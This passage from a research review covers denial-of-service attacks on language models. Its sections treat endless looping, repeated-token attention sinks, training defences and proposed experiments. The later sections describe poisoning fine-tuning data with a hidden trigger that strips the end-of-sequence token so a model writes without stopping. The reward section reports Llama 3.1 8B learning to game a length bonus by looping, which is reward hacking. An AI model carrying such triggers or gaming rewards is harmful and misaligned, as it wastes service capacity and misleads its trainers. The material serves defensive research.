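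The effect appeared even for random tokens, but it was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so the sentences a model writes this way have high probability and are prone to looping. This fits the observation in *LoopLLM* that, with a chat model, the repetition has to start in the output.

Xu and colleagues explain looping as a shortcut the model learns. When the current words match an earlier passage, the model copies whatever came next. Imitating people can't alone account for this, since only 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text they used for training repeated the one before. The shortcut is usually helpful because names and technical terms recur. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) traces it to components called induction heads. If the text contains token A followed by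 token B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B, even in sequences of random tokens. Zhang and colleagues describe later work that found neurons downstream of these heads, some of which detect a repeated pattern while others amplify the copying. A defence can't just remove the copying mechanism, because the model needs it for ordinary text.

### When a loop never ends

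Hammouri and colleagues worked out when a loop is certain to continue forever. Their theorem makes two assumptions. The temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of token is, must be zero, which amounts to greedy decoding. The model must also have a sliding context window, meaning that it reads only the most recent $w$ tokens and forgets anything earlier. Now let the output begin with $b$ arbitrary tokens and then repeat a cycle of $c$ tokens. The theorem states that the output never ends if and only if it is still following the cycle after

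$$b+c+w$$

tokens. A tiny example shows why. Let the window hold four tokens, and let the model write "Sure" and then alternate between "tea" and "cake". Here $b=1$, $c=2$ and $w=4$, so the theorem requires seven tokens.

| Output token | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | Sure, tea, cake, tea | cake |
| 6th | tea, cake, tea, cake | tea |
| 7th | cake, tea, cake, tea | cake |
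| 8th | tea, cake, tea, cake | tea |

The model receives the same input for the 8th token as it did for the 6th. At temperature zero the same input always gives the same output, so the model must output "tea" again and keep repeating the loop forever. After only five tokens the loop was not guaranteed, because the model had not yet received a window without "Sure" in it and might have output EOS when it did.

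Both assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real services. Much serving software ends a reply when the window is full instead of sliding the window. Output caps also end replies long before the condition can be checked on a model with a large window. The version of GPT-4o in these experiments, for example, had a window of 128,000 tokens, but its replies stopped at 4,096. This hardly matters for denial of service, because a loop that lasts until the cap is already harmful.

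The temperature assumption is less restrictive than it looks. Many services use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9. If the next token in a loop has a probability of 0.95, the sampler keeps only that token and can't pick EOS. The theorem is also consistent with the proof by Du and colleagues that a Transformer never writes forever, because their proof requires sampling from the full set of probabilities.

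In one experiment at temperature 1, only about four in ten attempts started a loop, but a loop could then continue for more than 250,000 tokens. If the software was sampling from the full probabilities, the chance of leaving the loop had to be below 0.0003% per token for the loop to have even a 50% chance of lasting that long. GPT-4o's reported probabilities also show a loop becoming harder to leave. As the model repeated a single word, the rises in its probability of breaking out became smaller and less frequent.

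Loops of this kind can also start without an attacker. Hammouri and colleagues first noticed them in systems that search a collection of documents and add the results to the prompt. They built 20 such systems from a company's emails and asked them nonsense questions, with instructions to answer with nonsense. About 0.1% of the questions produced an endless loop. In each case the retrieved text contained repetition, such as the same email header several times.

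### Does training have to cover every input?

To find out how common such prompts are, Hammouri and colleagues ran an automated search on the instruction-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They picked 100 tokens at random from the vocabulary. For each token, the search looked for 100 different three-token inputs that would make the model write it twice. Although the search did not look for endless output, 1,512 of the 10,000 inputs, or about 15%, produced replies that did not halt. The paper does not specify how long a reply had to run to count. For the token with the most such replies, 50 of the 100 inputs produced them.

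The 15% applies only to inputs that the search had already selected for pushing the model towards repetition, not to all three-token inputs. The experiment does show that inputs that cause loops are easy to find. Hammouri and colleagues also argue that, however well a model is trained, "it is impossible to cover the entire input space", so it may still fail on inputs unlike natural language.

Training can't cover every possible input. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $2\times10^{15}$ possible three-token inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take 66 years. But a model doesn't need to see an input in training to handle it correctly. Almost every question people send to a chatbot is new in its exact wording, yet the model usually ends its reply.

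The theorem describes what follows if a cycle survives for long enough, but it does not imply that loops must exist. A model with a window of thousands of tokens could make EOS the most likely token whenever the last 200 tokens consist of one short passage repeated. Under greedy decoding, no short cycle would then last long enough to satisfy the theorem's condition. This rule takes a few lines of code and works for every word in the vocabulary. A network might learn something close to it from a modest number of examples, if they are varied enough.

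The input space is too large for testing to guarantee that a model is safe. If training made 99.99% of three-token inputs safe, about 200 billion would still cause loops, and an attacker needs only one. It is more useful to measure how hard those inputs are to find. Repeating the same search on the model after training would measure this directly, with 15% as the starting point. Hammouri and colleagues did not train a model, but they recommend fine-tuning on long repetitive inputs paired with replies that end, so they evidently expect some benefit despite their argument about coverage.

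Hammouri and colleagues found that the base version of Llama 3 fell into a loop after almost any repeated token. The instruction-tuned version resisted such inputs, but it still looped when a prompt led it to produce the repetitive text itself. A similar approach also made several commercial models loop. Hammouri and colleagues infer that fine-tuning teaches a model to avoid the state in which it loops, but doesn't change how it behaves in that state. If so, adding more prompts to the training set would help less than adding examples that begin in the middle of a loop.

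### Repeated tokens and attention sinks

A model asked to repeat one word many times can also eventually switch to unrelated text, which sometimes includes passages memorised from the training data. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) studied the cause in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*.

They traced the switch to attention sinks. Attention is the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes the current one, and a language model normally gives a disproportionate share of it to the very first token. The first token acts as a place to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere, which appears to help the model write fluently. In Llama 2, this works in two steps:

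1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its components prefer to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself. The layer therefore gives it a distinctive representation.
2. One or two neurons in an early layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to the token's representation. Later layers then give it a great deal of attention.

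A long run of identical tokens disrupts the first step. When a token can attend only to copies of itself, the result is much like that of a token attending to itself alone. Yona and colleagues proved that, as the number of copies grows, the representation of the last copy approaches that of the same token alone.

The main idea of the proof is that the text before the repetition gets a shrinking share of the attention. Let $k$ tokens come before $n$ copies, and let none of those $k$ tokens receive more than $r$ times as much attention as a copy. Their combined share is then at most

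$$\frac{kr}{kr+n}.$$

With $k=10$ and $r=5$, the limit is 50% after 50 copies, 4.8% after 1,000 and 0.5% after 10,000. In the experiments, false sinks appeared after about 450 repetitions in the first Llama model, 1,000 in Llama 2 and 4,000 in Llama 3. When Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons from the second step, the large values fell for both the true first token and the copies, which is good evidence that the same neurons cause the large values in both. But not every token creates a sink when repeated, so other factors must be involved.

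The repetition doesn't have to be exact. In Llama 2, different components of the first attention layer handle different groups of tokens. Two different tokens from the same group can affect the layer much as two copies of one token would, so that each receives the very large values that normally belong to the first token. A filter that looks for a repeated word would miss such an input. Training on examples that repeat a single word might not protect against it either, although nobody has tested this. Yona and colleagues did not measure how often the extended attack succeeds, and they found this first-layer behaviour only in Llama 2.

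Their correction changes the model's computation without training. In Llama 2, it takes one sink neuron's value at the second token, where that value is normally low, and assigns it to the same neuron at every later token. Only the true first token can then become a sink. They show the effect on repeated inputs through examples rather than a success rate. On five standard benchmarks and three models, scores changed by between −1.83 and +0.97 percentage points. Llama 2 improved on four of the five benchmarks, while Mistral 7B got slightly worse on all five. Such a correction is attractive because it applies to any input that works through the same neuron, so it needs no list of triggers.

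The correction, however, addresses a different failure from denial of service. Zhang and colleagues list attention sinks among the weaknesses that make repetition easier to sustain, but in these experiments the model fails by stopping the repetition. With the correction, the model keeps repeating the word as the prompt asked. That may protect the training data, but it does not make the model end its reply.

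### Why reasoning models loop

As models grew and their training data improved, loops became less common in ordinary chat models, but they returned with reasoning models. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* tested several open ones on 60 problems from a secondary-school mathematics contest and counted a reply as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. Every reasoning model looped under greedy decoding. In one family, the 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its replies and the 32-billion-parameter model in 37%.

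OpenThinker3, a small model trained on the reasoning of a teacher model, looped in 30% of its replies, while its teacher looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the difference must come from errors in learning. The small model also looped more often on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%).

The paper describes two ways in which such errors produce loops. In the first, the step that would make progress is hard to learn, but an easy step that leads back to earlier text is also available. Let the training data take the easy step with probability $p$ and the right step with probability $1-p$. A student that cannot tell the right step from $n-1$ others spreads its probability over all $n$ of them, giving each

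$$\frac{1-p}{n}.$$

With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, each candidate has probability 0.14 and the easy step has probability 0.3. The teacher would usually move forward, but the student always goes back under greedy decoding.

To check this, the researchers trained a small Transformer to navigate a simple network of paths. Five paths led from a central point, and only one reached the goal. In the training examples, each step moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. Under greedy decoding, the model mostly went back and forth between the start and the central point. It reached the goal in 5% of cases, while picking a path at random would have succeeded in 20%. The loops disappeared when the paths were shorter, which made the right choice easier to learn.

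A model can also fall into a loop when no step is hard. In another version of the task, the training examples showed random choices among the five paths, with a return to the start after each wrong one. The model learned nearly equal probabilities, but its small errors persisted from one visit to the next, so greedy decoding kept choosing the same one or two paths. Accuracy was 44%. The researchers then changed the training examples so that a path already tried became 10 percentage points less likely to be tried again. Accuracy rose to 100% and the model never repeated a path, without a repetition penalty or any example instructing it to stop.

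Raising the temperature reduced loops in both the toy task and real models, but did not always fix the underlying errors. In a version of the first task where the training examples sometimes explored wrong paths, the model's output at temperature 1 was 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's would be.

All of this concerns ordinary problems, without an attacker. An attacker can choose hard problems, which cause the most loops. Training a reasoning model to give EOS more probability after a repetition would address the loop but not its cause. If the model loops because it can't find the next step, it also has to learn either that step or when to give up, and some problems will always be too hard for it to learn the step.

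### Training objectives that discourage repetition

The experiments that trained models against repetition differ mainly in what they do with repeated text. The table uses the passage "She sold the boat. She sold the boat. She sold the boat."

| Method | What training does with the passage |
|---|---|
| Unlikelihood training | If the model wrote the passage itself, lowers the probability of the tokens in the repeated parts |
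| Training on repeated sentences | Creates the passage by copying one sentence, then trains the model to find each copy less likely than the last |
| Repetition dropout | Sometimes hides the repeated words from the model's attention |
| HAPAX | Leaves out of the loss the tokens that the model could predict by copying |

Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, introduced the first method. When their 16-layer model continued a text under greedy decoding, 43% of the short word sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human writing. They blamed the standard training objective, which rewards a model only for giving the correct next token a high probability. Their objective adds a penalty for a set $C$ of unwanted tokens:

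$$\mathcal L_t=-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\sum_{c\in C}\log\big(1-p_\theta(c\mid x_{<t})\big).$$

The first term is the standard loss for the correct token $x_t$, given the preceding text $x_{<t}$. The second term, weighted by $\alpha$, grows quickly as an unwanted token $c$ becomes more likely.

In the simplest version, $C$ contains every earlier token in a human-written text except the correct next one. This takes little compute, but the model hardly ever encounters a loop in training, because people don't write them. A second version lets the model continue a text by itself and penalises the sequences that it repeats. This reduced repetition substantially in fewer than 1,500 updates. Human judges preferred the resulting text, and the model predicted ordinary text about as well as before.

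Training against repetition is an incomplete defence against runaway output because it makes repetition less likely without specifically making the end-of-sequence token (EOS) more likely. For example, a model that has written "lemon" many times might give another "lemon" a probability of 0.98 and EOS 0.0001. If training lowers the first figure to 0.5 and all other tokens gain in proportion, EOS rises to 0.0025, but the model is still about 200 times as likely to write some other token as to stop. It may then ramble instead of looping. A defender would also need to add training examples that end.

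Xu and colleagues dealt with the shortage of loops in training data by making them. They picked a sentence from the training text and repeated it until it filled the model's input, up to 1,536 tokens. For each token in each copy, they used the loss

$$\mathcal L=-\log\big(1-|p_n-\lambda p_{n-1}|\big),$$

where $p_n$ is the token's probability in copy $n$, and $p_{n-1}$ is its probability in the copy before, which the update treats as fixed. The loss is lowest when $p_n=\lambda p_{n-1}$. With $\lambda=0.5$, a token that starts at 0.4 should fall to 0.2 in the next copy, then 0.1, and below 0.0004 after ten. This turns self-reinforcement into its opposite. Half of the updates used this loss and half used ordinary text, so that the model could still repeat names and set phrases where they belong.

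The trained model repeated itself much less and did not get worse at predicting ordinary text. The method also improved a model that summarised news articles. It is the most promising method in the table for the defence, because the examples take almost no effort to make and cover every depth of a loop up to the length of the input. It also teaches the model a general rule about repetition, which gives some reason to expect it to work for sentences outside the training set. But Xu and colleagues designed and tested it for ordinary writing, not for inputs optimised to cause a loop. Their main measurement of repetition used continuations of a fixed 200 tokens, so it can't show whether a reply would have ended.

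*Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) disputes Welleck and colleagues' explanation. It found a strong correlation between repetition in a model's training data and repetition in its output, and argues that earlier methods worked mainly because they penalised the repetition in the data. The paper's method, repetition dropout, reduced repetition more than the alternatives tested, but may make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The tests again used standard writing benchmarks.

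The path-finding experiments on reasoning models support the view that training data contributes to looping. When one training example in a thousand was an endless loop, the model's probability of going back rose towards 1 as it repeated itself. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. So a few looping examples can make repetition self-reinforcing, at least in a toy task. This is another reason to leave looping text out of the standard loss.

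*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) introduced HAPAX, the most recent of these methods, to study how models learn from the contents of a prompt, not to resist attacks. The researchers trained two models from scratch with a billion parameters each, one normally and one without any loss on tokens it could predict by copying from earlier in the text. Those tokens made up 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens.

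HAPAX would have two drawbacks as a defence. It applies from the start of training, so a developer could not simply add it to a finished model. It also only stops rewarding the model for copying; it does not penalise loops or teach the model to end them.

These experiments used models that are small by current standards, and the first three methods date from before reasoning models became common. A more important limitation for unseen triggers is that the evidence comes from ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues include unlikelihood training in their survey of defences, but note that only a small subset of the methods they cover explicitly defends against attacks. Lower repetition on Wikipedia articles is encouraging, but an attacker looks for the rare inputs that still make the model repeat itself, and these would barely affect an average over ordinary text.

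### When the reward itself encourages loops

Reinforcement learning can create loops as well as remove them. Rui, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Inference-Time Compute for Medical Reasoning via Uncertainty Quantification*, wanted models to answer easy medical questions briefly and think longer about hard ones. Their reward paid for short replies when the model answered an easy question correctly. When it answered a hard question wrongly, the reward included a bonus for length, to encourage more reasoning:

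$$0.5\times\min\!\left(1,\;\rho\,\frac{L}{\bar L}-1\right).$$

$L$ is the length of the reply, $\bar L$ is a running average for hard questions, and $\rho$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and is higher when the model is more certain of its words. A wrong reply of average length earns no bonus, but one twice as long can earn the full 0.5. Repeating a phrase is the easiest way to reach that length. It probably also raises $\rho$, since a model is very certain of its words inside a loop. As replies get longer, the average rises, so the model has to write even more to earn the same bonus.

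Llama 3.1 8B learned to do this. Rui and colleagues prevented it by subtracting a penalty for repeated word sequences from the reward. For comparison, they also ran the training without the penalty. The results are averages over six sets of medical questions.

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | Average reply length |
|---|---|---|
| Before the length reward | 56.7% | 410 tokens |
| Length reward without the repetition penalty | 13.3% | 1,024 tokens |
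| Length reward with the repetition penalty | 55.6% | 64 tokens |

Without the penalty, every reply ran until the software cut it off at the 1,024-token limit. The penalty acts only during training, unlike the repetition penalties that serving software can apply while a model generates text. Qwen 2.5 7B, trained the same way, didn't develop loops and didn't need the penalty.

The difference between 13% and 56% is weak evidence about resistance to triggers, because the questions were ordinary and the penalty mostly fixed a problem that the length bonus had created. It is more useful as a warning to anyone who adds denial-of-service triggers to reinforcement learning. Many triggers are hard or impossible to answer correctly, so rewarding extra length when the answer is wrong would train the model to give them overlong responses.

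## Experiments that trained models against slowdown attacks

A few studies have trained models on attacks designed to waste their computation, then attacked them again. The models classify sentences or images, or find objects in pictures. Because they don't generate text, they cannot produce runaway output, and the attacks add computation in other ways. The studies still provide the most direct evidence on whether training can protect a model's computing time. Their results range from a near-complete recovery to a defence that added more computation than the attack did.

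### How a multi-exit model saves work

A multi-exit model has small classifiers, called exits, attached to its intermediate layers. When it stops at an exit, it skips the remaining layers. Some models stop when an exit's confidence passes a threshold such as 0.9. Others stop when exits have agreed with the one before them a set number of times in a row, called the patience. With a patience of 6, seven exits in a row must give the same answer.

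Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, introduced a score called efficacy to measure the savings. They plot the share of test inputs that have exited by each fraction of the model's full computation, and efficacy is the area under that curve. It is close to 1 if nearly all inputs exit at the start and close to 0 if nearly all run to the end. For a model with 12 equal layers, the usual way of estimating the area gives

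$$E=1-\frac{L-0.5}{12},$$

where $L$ is the average layer at which inputs exit. Even if every input runs through all 12 layers, $E$ comes out at 0.04 rather than 0. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SlowBERT*, a study of attacks on multi-exit text classifiers, report this very pairing: an average exit at layer 12.000 and a score of 0.041.

### Training that removed the savings

Coalson and colleagues tested adversarial training on small early-exit text classifiers. Their attack, WAFFLE, replaces words with near-synonyms to make the prediction at every exit as uncertain as possible. In one film review, it changed "movie" to "cinematography" and "job" to "worked", which moved the exit from layer 7 to layer 12.

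Each classifier used PABEE, a patience-based method, and learned either RTE, which involves deciding whether one sentence follows from another, or SST-2, which involves deciding whether a film review is positive. Coalson and colleagues trained one set of models on ordinary attacks, which aim to cause wrong answers, and another on a fast version of WAFFLE. They then tested the trained models against a stronger version of WAFFLE. Each cell below gives the value on ordinary inputs, followed by the value under the stronger attack.

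| Training | Patience | RTE accuracy | RTE efficacy | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 79% → 57% | 0.24 → 0.09 | 93% → 50% | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| Ordinary attacks | 6 | 81% → 60% | 0.04 → 0.04 | 92% → 59% | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Slowdown attacks | 6 | 78% → 56% | 0.04 → 0.04 | 92% → 61% | 0.04 → 0.04 |
| Ordinary attacks | 2 | 72% → 59% | 0.13 → 0.14 | 89% → 56% | 0.08 → 0.07 |
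| Slowdown attacks | 2 | 53% → 53% | 0.65 → 0.65 | 90% → 57% | 0.05 → 0.04 |

With a patience of 6, the attack could not slow the trained models because they already ran every input through all 12 layers. By the formula above, the undefended RTE model used about 9.6 layers on ordinary inputs and 11.4 under attack, so training made every input use slightly more layers than an attacked input had before. Training also did little to protect accuracy, which still fell under attack by more than 20 points on RTE and 30 on SST-2.

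Coalson and colleagues then lowered the patience to 2 so that the models would exit sooner. Only one of the four models did so to any useful extent, using about 4.7 layers on RTE. The attack changed neither its efficacy nor its accuracy of 53%. However, RTE has only two answers, so 53% is close to guessing, and a model that gave the same answer to every input would also be unaffected by changes of wording.

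The other patience-2 results suggest a more specific problem than the trade-off Coalson and colleagues see between efficiency and robustness to slowdown. With a patience of 2, a model stops when three exits in a row agree. If each exit picked one of the two answers at random, a 12-layer model would stop after about 6.4 layers on average. The trained SST-2 models took about 11.5 and 11.9 layers on ordinary inputs, although their final accuracy was around 90%. Their exits must therefore have kept switching between answers, which uncertainty alone would not explain. Perhaps the training damaged the exits or never trained them properly. Although the experiment is good evidence that this particular training failed, it only weakly supports the claim that every robust multi-exit model must be slow.

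The test ran a new search against the defended models, stronger than the one used in training, but it still only substituted words, as the training examples did. Coalson and colleagues note that they did not try edits to single characters or whole sentences. SlowBERT can also introduce typing errors, such as swapping two letters or writing "0" for "o". Another attack, in *Dynamic Transformers Provide a False Sense of Efficiency* (2023), reduced the savings of several multi-exit models by 80% on average. Either attack would have been a useful held-out test.

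### Training that kept some of the savings

Hong and colleagues had obtained a better result three years earlier with an image classifier. Their attack, DeepSloth, lowers the exits' confidence in their predictions by changing pixels too slightly for people to notice. They used the VGG-16 network and CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. To make the defended versions, they first trained the network itself on attacks that cause wrong answers, then trained its exits on different mixtures of attacks.

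| Attacks used to train the exits | Efficacy, ordinary → DeepSloth | Accuracy, ordinary → DeepSloth |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended network) | 0.77 → 0.01 | 89% → 13% |
| Wrong-answer attacks | 0.61 → 0.33 | 72% → 70% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 → 0.44 | 72% → 67% |
| Both | 0.61 → 0.33 | 73% → 70% |

Subtracting efficacy from 1 gives roughly the share of the full computation that the model uses. DeepSloth raised that share from 23% to 99% in the undefended model, but only from 26% to 56% in the model whose exits had been trained on the attack. The training cut the slowdown from a factor of about four to about two and kept nearly all the savings on ordinary pictures, but it lowered accuracy by 17 points. Hong and colleagues considered the protection inadequate and suggested flagging users whose inputs bypass the early exits unusually often.

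The row for wrong-answer attacks is the most relevant to unseen triggers because that model was never trained on a slowdown attack. It still kept an efficacy of 0.33 against one, while the undefended model had almost none, so some protection carried over to an attack with a different aim. But both attacks change pixels within the same small limit, so this is a much smaller step than going from repeated words to reasoning puzzles. Protection carried over poorly in the other direction. Against an attack that tries to make all the exits wrong, the model whose exits were trained on DeepSloth was right only 14% of the time, compared with 35% for a model whose exits were trained on that attack.

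The survey by Gu and colleagues lists a stronger result, from a method called expedited adversarial training. Under attack, inputs to the undefended model exited at layer 11.49 on average. Training lowered this to between 6.1 and 6.4, the level for ordinary inputs, but reduced accuracy by 8 to 18 points. The survey's table omits the model, data set and attack. The figures would fit a 12-layer text classifier like those in *SlowBERT*, but *SlowBERT* tested no defence and left adversarial training to future work.

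This seems to contradict Coalson and colleagues, whose trained models mostly ran to layer 12. Both results could be right, because the two kinds of training involved different trade-offs. Their patience-6 models kept almost all their accuracy on ordinary inputs but lost all their computational savings, while expedited training recovered the savings but reduced accuracy. Differences in the exit rule could also matter, since an attacker can defeat patience by making the exits disagree, even if each one is confident.

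The exit layer alone does not show which defence was better. The RTE model with 53% accuracy exited even earlier than layer 6 because it was doing little better than guessing. An accuracy loss of 8 to 18 points is far less extreme, but some of the early exits could still be wrong answers.

The expedited result is also unlikely to come from an attack re-optimised against the defence. Gu and colleagues conclude that none of the defences they reviewed had faced an attacker who adapted to it. Their table contains an exception, a set of twelve input filters that adaptive attacks defeated almost completely, but it lists no such test for expedited training. Coalson and colleagues therefore used a harder test than the one behind the expedited result, on a defence that had already failed on ordinary inputs.

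### Object detectors

Training against slowdown attacks has succeeded most clearly with object detectors, which draw boxes around the things they recognise in an image. A detector first proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them and removes the duplicates. Once the number of boxes passes a threshold, the time this second step takes grows with the square of that number. An attacker can therefore slow the detector with small pixel changes that make it propose thousands of boxes around nothing.

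Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, trained three generations of YOLO, a popular family of object detectors, to resist slowdown attacks. They trained on pixel changes that raised the detector's objectness loss, which measures how badly it confuses objects with background, and kept the attacks used for testing out of training. These changes affected the detector's output in nearly the same way as one published attack, with a cosine similarity between 0.875 and 0.95, where 1 means the same direction. Changes that targeted how the detector labels objects reached at most 0.2.

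The search also concentrated on the background, where phantom boxes appear most easily. Training continued until attacks produced few enough boxes for a given chip to process in time.

Wang and colleagues tested the detectors with three published attacks. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and vehicles, the defence raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second, above the usual real-time standard of 30. In a separate measurement on the same device, an undefended YOLOv5 took 30.3 milliseconds to process an ordinary image and 100.8 to process an attacked one. The trained version took 29.8 milliseconds to process the attacked image.

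The loss in accuracy depended heavily on the images. YOLOv5's detection score fell from 73.3 to 68.9 out of 100 on one standard collection, and from 50.7 to 34.6 on driving scenes, a drop that would be serious for a vehicle.

These results show protection against unseen attacks only in a limited sense. All three attacks flood the same clean-up step by making the detector too confident that boxes contain objects, so training against that shared weakness protected against all three. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to train against inputs that lower the stopping probability, whatever the inputs look like.

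However, the paper does not state whether Wang and colleagues optimised the attacks again after training. Attacks on detectors are fragile. Gu and colleagues describe an independent evaluation in which none of four such attacks, including the three used here, transferred to another YOLO version or model size. If Wang and colleagues reused images optimised against the original detectors, some of the recovery could come from the change in weights alone.

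Zhang and colleagues cite this training as a defence in their survey of threats to language models, although it involves no text generation. Gu and colleagues point out that the method assumes the attack changes pixels and cannot address a prompt whose meaning calls for a long output. Detection also differs from text generation because each point in an image either contains an object or does not, while the right length of a reply depends on what the user needs. Four of the researchers who developed the detector defence later co-wrote *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, which describes adversarial training as impractical for large language models.

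### The missing experiment on text generators

No published study appears to have trained a text-generating model on denial-of-service triggers and then tested it on trigger families left out of training. The survey by Gu and colleagues lists only two defences based on adversarial training, the one for detectors and the one whose effect was measured by exit layer. Such an experiment would not be difficult to design.

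The experiment needs at least two models with open weights, because searching for new suffixes uses the model's gradients. One should be a chat model and the other a reasoning model, since puzzles mainly lengthen the reasoning before an answer. Models with about 8 billion parameters each would be large enough for a first test. The experimenter would train four versions of each model, leaving out a different trigger family each time.

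| Held-out family | What the test would reveal |
|---|---|
| Repeated tokens | Whether a model can leave a loop after training only on other kinds of long output |
| Optimised suffixes | Whether readable training examples protect against gibberish |
| Plain-language requests | Whether the model can tell a pointless long request from a useful one |
| Reasoning puzzles | Whether learning to end an answer also shortens the reasoning before it |

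A fifth version would train on all four families. Every version should train on the same number of triggers, because otherwise an effect of the number of triggers could be mistaken for an effect of their type. Some triggers, such as those in *LoopLLM*, belong to two families, and the experimenter should leave them out of training whenever either family is held out. The experimenter should also reserve some tokens and wordings from the training families for testing, to measure whether protection extends only to new tokens and wordings or also to new families.

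One essential control is a copy of the model fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary data. Without it, an experimenter could mistake ordinary change for protection, because old triggers can fail on a changed model even if it has no defence. When Coalson and colleagues made WAFFLE texts for one model and used them on another that differed only in its random seed, the attack lost about half its effect. Similarly, in tests on text generators in *ThinkTrap* (2025), prompts designed for one reasoning model also worked well on others fine-tuned on the same data, but were largely ineffective on newer models.

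The other control is a copy of the model trained only to answer ordinary prompts more briefly, without any triggers. If it resists held-out triggers as well as the adversarially trained versions do, training on triggers added nothing beyond a general preference for short replies.

The experimenter should also search for new triggers against every version of the model, including the controls, using the same amount of computation for each. The most informative result would be how much computation an attacker needs before half of the attempts succeed. If training raises that amount a hundredfold, it is a useful defence even though attacks remain possible.

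The main measure has to avoid the problem in the experiment by Coalson and colleagues. Studies often divide a model's cost under attack by the same model's cost on ordinary inputs. Their patience-6 models would score a perfect 1 on this measure, because they were equally slow on everything. It is better to compare with the original model:

$$A=\frac{\text{average output of the trained model on triggers}}{\text{average output of the original model on ordinary prompts}}.$$

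When the score counts layers instead of tokens, the undefended SST-2 model scores about 1.4 under attack and the trained model about 1.5, which shows that training did not reduce the slowdown. A model can also give short outputs because it no longer does its job, so experimenters should separately test whether each version still completes legitimate long tasks.

Averages also hide rare runaway replies, so the results should include the share of replies that reach the output cap. If a model gives one reply to each of 300 held-out triggers in a family and none reaches the cap, the true rate for triggers of the same kind is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Some tests should start in the middle of a loop, to measure how well the model recovers from loops as well as how well it avoids them.

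Finally, shorter replies may not make the service much faster for other users. In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang and colleagues filled a server with long replies induced by *LoopLLM*. Even when 50 to 75% of requests were malicious, ordinary users waited only about 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token, and each later token took about 7% longer. The simulation by Liu and colleagues found a much larger effect. One likely reason is how close each system was to capacity, since Wang and colleagues caused severe delays once they filled the server's memory. The experiment should therefore measure ordinary users' waiting times on both a lightly loaded and a nearly full server, including the slowest 1% of requests.

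A university group could run this experiment on models of this size. Each base model would have eight versions: the original, two controls and five trained on triggers. With 300 triggers from each of the four families, five replies per trigger and a cap of 16,384 tokens per reply, testing all eight versions would generate at most about 790 million tokens. A GPU that generates 5,000 tokens per second across a batch would finish in under two days. Fifty full suffix searches against each version would process about 16 billion more tokens, but models process existing text much faster than they generate new text.

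## Triggers planted in training data, and whether training removes them

The attacks described so far exploit weaknesses that a model already has. An attacker who can reach the training data or the weights can create a new weakness by planting a trigger. The trigger can be almost anything, such as a rare word or a style of writing, and the model behaves normally without it, so ordinary tests miss it. The inner search of adversarial training may miss it too, because that search mostly covers prompts close to ordinary ones. The defender therefore has to train away a behaviour without knowing what sets it off.

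### One poisoned example

In October 2024, Gao and colleagues published what they describe as the first denial-of-service attack on language models through poisoned data. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o on ten examples, one of them poisoned, and the model then filled its output cap when asked to repeat something. Customers of that service can upload examples but can't directly alter the weights or the training procedure. Training cost less than a dollar. The model's scores on two sets of ordinary questions did not change, and its replies to them did not get longer.

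The poisoned model repeated whatever the request named but ignored the requested number of repetitions, so it had apparently learned a general rule for repetition requests rather than memorised one reply. The rule did not carry over to other kinds of long output. Gao and colleagues also tried to plant counting, recursive patterns, long articles and source code, using one poisoned example for each. Counting worked for the exact request in the training data, but less reliably for other numbers. Recursive patterns, articles and code failed even on the exact request, with average replies of 396, 1,433 and 157 tokens respectively. Adding more poisoned examples made recursive patterns work, but not articles or code.

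Runaway behaviour seems to spread easily when a simple rule produces the next piece of text. Training a model to stop may have a similar limitation, since a rule for ending a repetition is much easier to state than one for ending an article.

### Whether shorter training examples would help

Gao and colleagues argue that a plain request can't make a model write more than the longest replies in its supervised fine-tuning data, and that their poisoned example worked by raising this limit. The longer they made that example, the longer GPT-4o's replies to repetition requests became. If they are right, a company that offers fine-tuning could protect its models by rejecting examples longer than, say, 2,000 tokens.

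The limit can't be quite so general, because longer poisoned examples did not lengthen the replies to other kinds of request, some of which asked for 16,000 words. Gao and colleagues weaken the idea further with another experiment, in which the attacker publishes an open model and controls all of its fine-tuning. They added a hidden trigger to 1% of the training prompts and removed EOS from the replies to those prompts. The table gives the average length in tokens of replies to prompts with the trigger, with each reply capped at 16,384 tokens.

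| Poisoned replies in the training data | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 135 | 153 | 125 |
| Ordinary replies without EOS | 135 | 152 | 2,843 |
| Short repetitions without EOS | 4,485 | 8,349 | 9,636 |
| Ordinary replies without EOS, plus a loss that suppresses EOS | 16,384 | 15,566 | 16,384 |

On Llama 2, repetitions only slightly longer than five tokens in the training examples were enough for the full effect, and the model then wrote thousands of tokens. A limit on the length of training examples would have let all of these through. Such a limit should help where the attacker can't remove EOS, as is presumably the case when a commercial service formats the examples itself, but it would also exclude legitimate long replies. A developer would do better to check that every example ends in EOS and to look for long repetitive replies.

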